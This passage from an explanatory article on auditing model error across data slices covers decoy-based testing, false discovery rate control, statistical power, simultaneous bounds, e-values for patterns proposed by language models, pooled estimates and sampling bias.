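| Needed rows near the end of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The three largest gaps on the discovery set shrank on the holdout set, as expected from the winner's curse, though these slices overlap. The last property has a negative gap, meaning the model made fewer errors when the needed rows came late.

Confirming a slice does not show which part of its description is related to the errors. JANUS confirmed a slice of long chains in running text, where the model got 23 of 40 wrong. But the model also got 29 of the other 40 long chains wrong, and those had properly formatted tables, so converting the running text into tables would be a poor repair. Repantis and colleagues treat the five long-chain results as one pattern.

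The next audit used samples from two public benchmarks. On 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model got 84 right. On 115 questions from LongBench v2, which tests reading of long documents, it got 56 right. JANUS tested properties such as question length and the position of the answer, 7 on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and confirmed none. SliceLine, the table search, found groups with 55% to 57% error on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2. Some of these groups combined two or three properties, but JANUS had tested properties only one at a time, so the audit does not show whether those combinations are real.

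A separate analysis of LongBench v2 used a different split of the data. Questions whose documents had many names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the others on the discovery set, but only 5 points lower on the holdout set. The original p-value was 0.008, which the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for 34 candidates raises to 34 × 0.00825 = 0.28. With 57 discovery questions split evenly and an error rate near 50%, the standard error of a gap is about 13 points, so the largest of 34 unrelated gaps would reach about 30 points by chance.

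The 5-point gap is also uncertain, because the holdout set had only 58 questions. Repantis and colleagues acknowledge that the drop does not show that the true difference is zero.

### Why decoys did no better than standard tests

With the same data and holdout check, Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit confirmed the same six properties as JANUS and none on either benchmark. This is unsurprising because the two rules are nearly the same. If 12 of 200 decoys reach a given gap, the chance of reaching it at random is about 0.06. Benjamini–Hochberg's threshold for the sixth of ten candidates is also 6 × 0.10/10 = 0.06. In effect, JANUS estimates p-values from a small pool of shuffles shared by all candidates, which adds noise.

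The evidence for some of the six properties is also modest. Only four passed an uncorrected test at the 5% level, so the other two must have p-values between 0.05 and 0.06.

To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that no pattern was real. On LongBench v2, JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5% of the shuffled audits, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a single property passes the discovery stage if it beats every decoy. If all 141 were interchangeable, one of the 41 properties would rank first 29% of the time. The measured rate was 23%, and the holdout check then removed most of these false patterns. In a rerun, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut the rate of false confirmations from 8.4% to 3.7%, but exact p-values need no decoys.

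### What an empty report can rule out

An audit can also miss real patterns. The probability that it detects a real effect of a given size is its power. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes with one real property, which covered half the questions and raised the error rate from a base of 40%:

| Audit | Confirmed if the true gap is 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Gap needed for 80% |
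|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup questions | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

The long chains were easy to confirm because their gap was 57.5 points. On MuSiQue, JANUS would report nothing in about 97% of audits if no property mattered, and would miss a single 15-point gap about 90% of the time. An empty report is therefore almost as likely with such a gap as without one, so it is weak evidence about whether the slices are sound.

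Larger samples make a slice more likely to pass the holdout check only if its true gap is above the 10-point minimum. By Repantis and colleagues' planning formula, a slice with a true 15-point gap needs about 280 holdout questions to pass 80% of the time if it contains half of them, and about 780 if it contains a tenth. A slice with a true gap of exactly 10 points would pass only about half the time, however large the sample.

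Medical audits can also have too few patients per group to detect small gaps. In simulations in *KAISEN* (2026), a test detected a 5-point gap 73% of the time with 8,000 patients per group and 9% of the time with 500. The median group in the paper's benchmark had 308 patients. Detection also depends on the method. In Debelak's simulations with 500 cases, a permutation test had low power whatever the size of the smaller group, while his test based on a running total of the errors kept high power when that group was only 20% of the sample. In another simulation, SliceLine with a weight of 0.6 missed the planted effect in all 24 conditions.

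*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that even the worst possible result may be inconclusive for the smallest slices. If a model gets half of all cases wrong, it would get every case in a slice of four wrong by chance 6% of the time. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) found that its test detected the same planted gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and 95% when it had 120. It recommends calling an undetected gap "unresolved" and reporting the smallest gap the audit could have found. For suspected harm in a group too small to test, the paper suggests examining how the decision procedure works and which features it uses.

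### Bounds that hold for every slice at once

To show that a slice is sound, an audit needs an upper bound on its gap. If the measured gap is 2 points and the margin of error is 6, the true gap could be 8, so an engineer who tolerates at most 5 could not approve the slice. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate bounds that hold for all the slices together:

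1. Draw a random resample of the test cases, as AutoSlicer does.
2. Record how far each slice's error moves from its original value, scaled for the size of the slice, and keep only the largest movement.
3. Repeat this hundreds of times and find the value that the largest movement stays below 95% of the time.
4. Convert this value back to each slice's scale to get its margin.

In large samples, there is a 95% chance that every bound is correct, so an engineer can look at all the results, pick the worst slice and still trust its bound. The method works with overlapping slices because their errors move together in the resamples. The guarantee is weaker in small samples. In simulations, bounds designed to hold 90% of the time held 82% to 84% of the time with 100 cases, and 88% to 91% with 1,600.

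Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging slices as failing than for approving them, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a wrong approval. They flag slices by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to their p-values. On COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, they looked for groups that it wrongly labelled high-risk at a rate at least 5 percentage points above average. The audit of 6,781 people flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, whereas earlier work had concentrated on race. For very large collections of slices, they advise using half the data to choose a short list and the other half to test it.

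### Testing candidates that a language model proposes

A language model that searches for patterns can keep generating candidates, so the number to be tested isn't known in advance. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five such methods on questions like when an image generator favours cats of a certain colour. They checked each reported pattern on 100 new outputs and estimated that between 40% and nearly all of the patterns were false. Testing patterns on fresh outputs before reporting them reduced the false share to around the 10% target, but also removed 36% of the true discoveries on average.

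Their tests use e-values. An e-value is like the money held after betting $1 that a pattern is real, and if the pattern is false, the money is not expected to grow. With one common setting, a batch of outputs with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, so two such batches give an e-value of 25. If the search tests 20 patterns and the limit on false discoveries is 10%, accepting five patterns requires each to have an e-value of at least 20/(0.10 × 5) = 40. A method that had to allow for 100 patterns in advance would require an e-value of at least 200 for each of the five.

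The statistical check in Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number of patterns actually tested. In one version, the language model that chooses what to test doesn't receive the outputs, only a rough category for the strength of the evidence, which prevents chance results from steering the search. DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee.

### Borrowing strength from related slices

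Testing shows whether a gap is real, but engineers also need to know its size, and small slices give poor estimates of it. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 620 women over 80, only 6 of whom are Hispanic. Related groups, such as other women over 80 and other Hispanic patients, provide useful information about those six.

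A standard approach pulls each slice's measured error towards what related slices would predict. The weight on the slice's own measurement is

weight = σ² / (σ² + d)

where σ² is the variance of the true error rates around the prediction, and d is the squared standard error of the measurement. Suppose similar slices average 20% error and their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. If a slice has 40 cases and a measured error rate of 40%, d is about 60 square points, and the weight is 25/(25 + 60) = 0.29. The combined estimate is 26%. With 400 cases, d falls to 6, the weight rises to 0.81 and the estimate is 36%.

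Herlihy and colleagues build the prediction from separate effects for age, sex and ethnicity, plus an adjustment for each exact combination. A penalty keeps the adjustments small unless the data strongly support larger ones. For groups of 25 or fewer, this method was much more accurate than measuring each group alone. It also narrowed the confidence intervals by up to 20%.

Companies that use the same model can also share results to better estimate its accuracy for each group. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) estimated the accuracy of an income model for groups within 50 US states and territories. Using results from the other states roughly halved the error of a typical state's estimates and made the estimates worse in only two.

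*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) also uses automatic grades. Suppose a language model judges 80% of all conversations on a topic successful. In a random sample of them, people rate 78% successful and the model rates 84% successful. The model's rate is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the topic is 74%. The method then moves this estimate closer to those for related topics. In tests on a benchmark and on real conversations, it was more accurate than correcting each topic separately.

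Pooling can hide the failure that slicing is meant to find. If the true error rate in the 40-case slice is 40%, an estimate of 26% hides most of the problem. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates tend to understate differences between groups, which could make a model look fairer than it is. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) adds that pooling improves accuracy on average but can make the interval for any single task unreliable. Pooled estimates are therefore better for ranking many slices than for approving a particular one, which still needs enough cases of its own.

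### When the population or the sample causes the gap

A gap can pass every statistical test without being a fault in the model. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish several ways groups can differ, which need different repairs. In the blood-test example from the first section, one group has more people with high readings, but a given reading means the same risk in both groups, so telling the model each person's group would not help. If instead a high reading meant a 60% risk of disease in one group and 20% in another of equal size, a model given only the reading would learn the average of 40% and answer "no" for everyone. If it were also given the group, it would answer "yes" for high readings in the first group, which would cut its error on them from 60% to 40%.

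Pfohl and colleagues distinguish these cases by weighting the whole test set so that its readings match one group's, then comparing its error rate with that group's. If the error rates match, as they do in the original blood-test example, the readings explain the gap. On US census data, they compared a model that predicts income with one that predicts enrolment in public health insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity as inputs improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the other inputs generally did not explain the gaps. For income, the improvement was smaller and the other inputs explained more of the gaps.

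This comparison can make a bad model look acceptable. Suppose the model in the original example answers "yes" to every high reading, although only 40% of people with high readings have the disease. Its error on high readings is 60% in both groups, so the weighted comparison shows no difference. Answering "no" instead would cut that error to 40%, which would reduce the overall error rate by 16 points in the group where 80% have high readings and by 4 points in the group where 20% do. Engineers should check whether a better model is possible before attributing a gap to the population.

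Biased sampling is harder to detect. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have a disease, and a hospital keeps records of everyone except half of the healthy people in the second group. In the records, 18% of that group are ill. A model that predicts 18% for the group will look accurate on these records, although it overstates the true risk by 8 percentage points. A holdout set drawn from the same records has the same bias, so none of the tests above would reveal it.

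More data collected the same way would not help either. Kawano and colleagues simulated ratings of chatbot answers in which people were about twice as likely to grade an answer that the user had rejected. The bias remained as the number of grades grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. If the hospital knows that it kept half of the healthy people's records, it can count each of those records twice to bring the estimate back to 10%. Otherwise, it needs a new random sample to tell whether the model needs repair.
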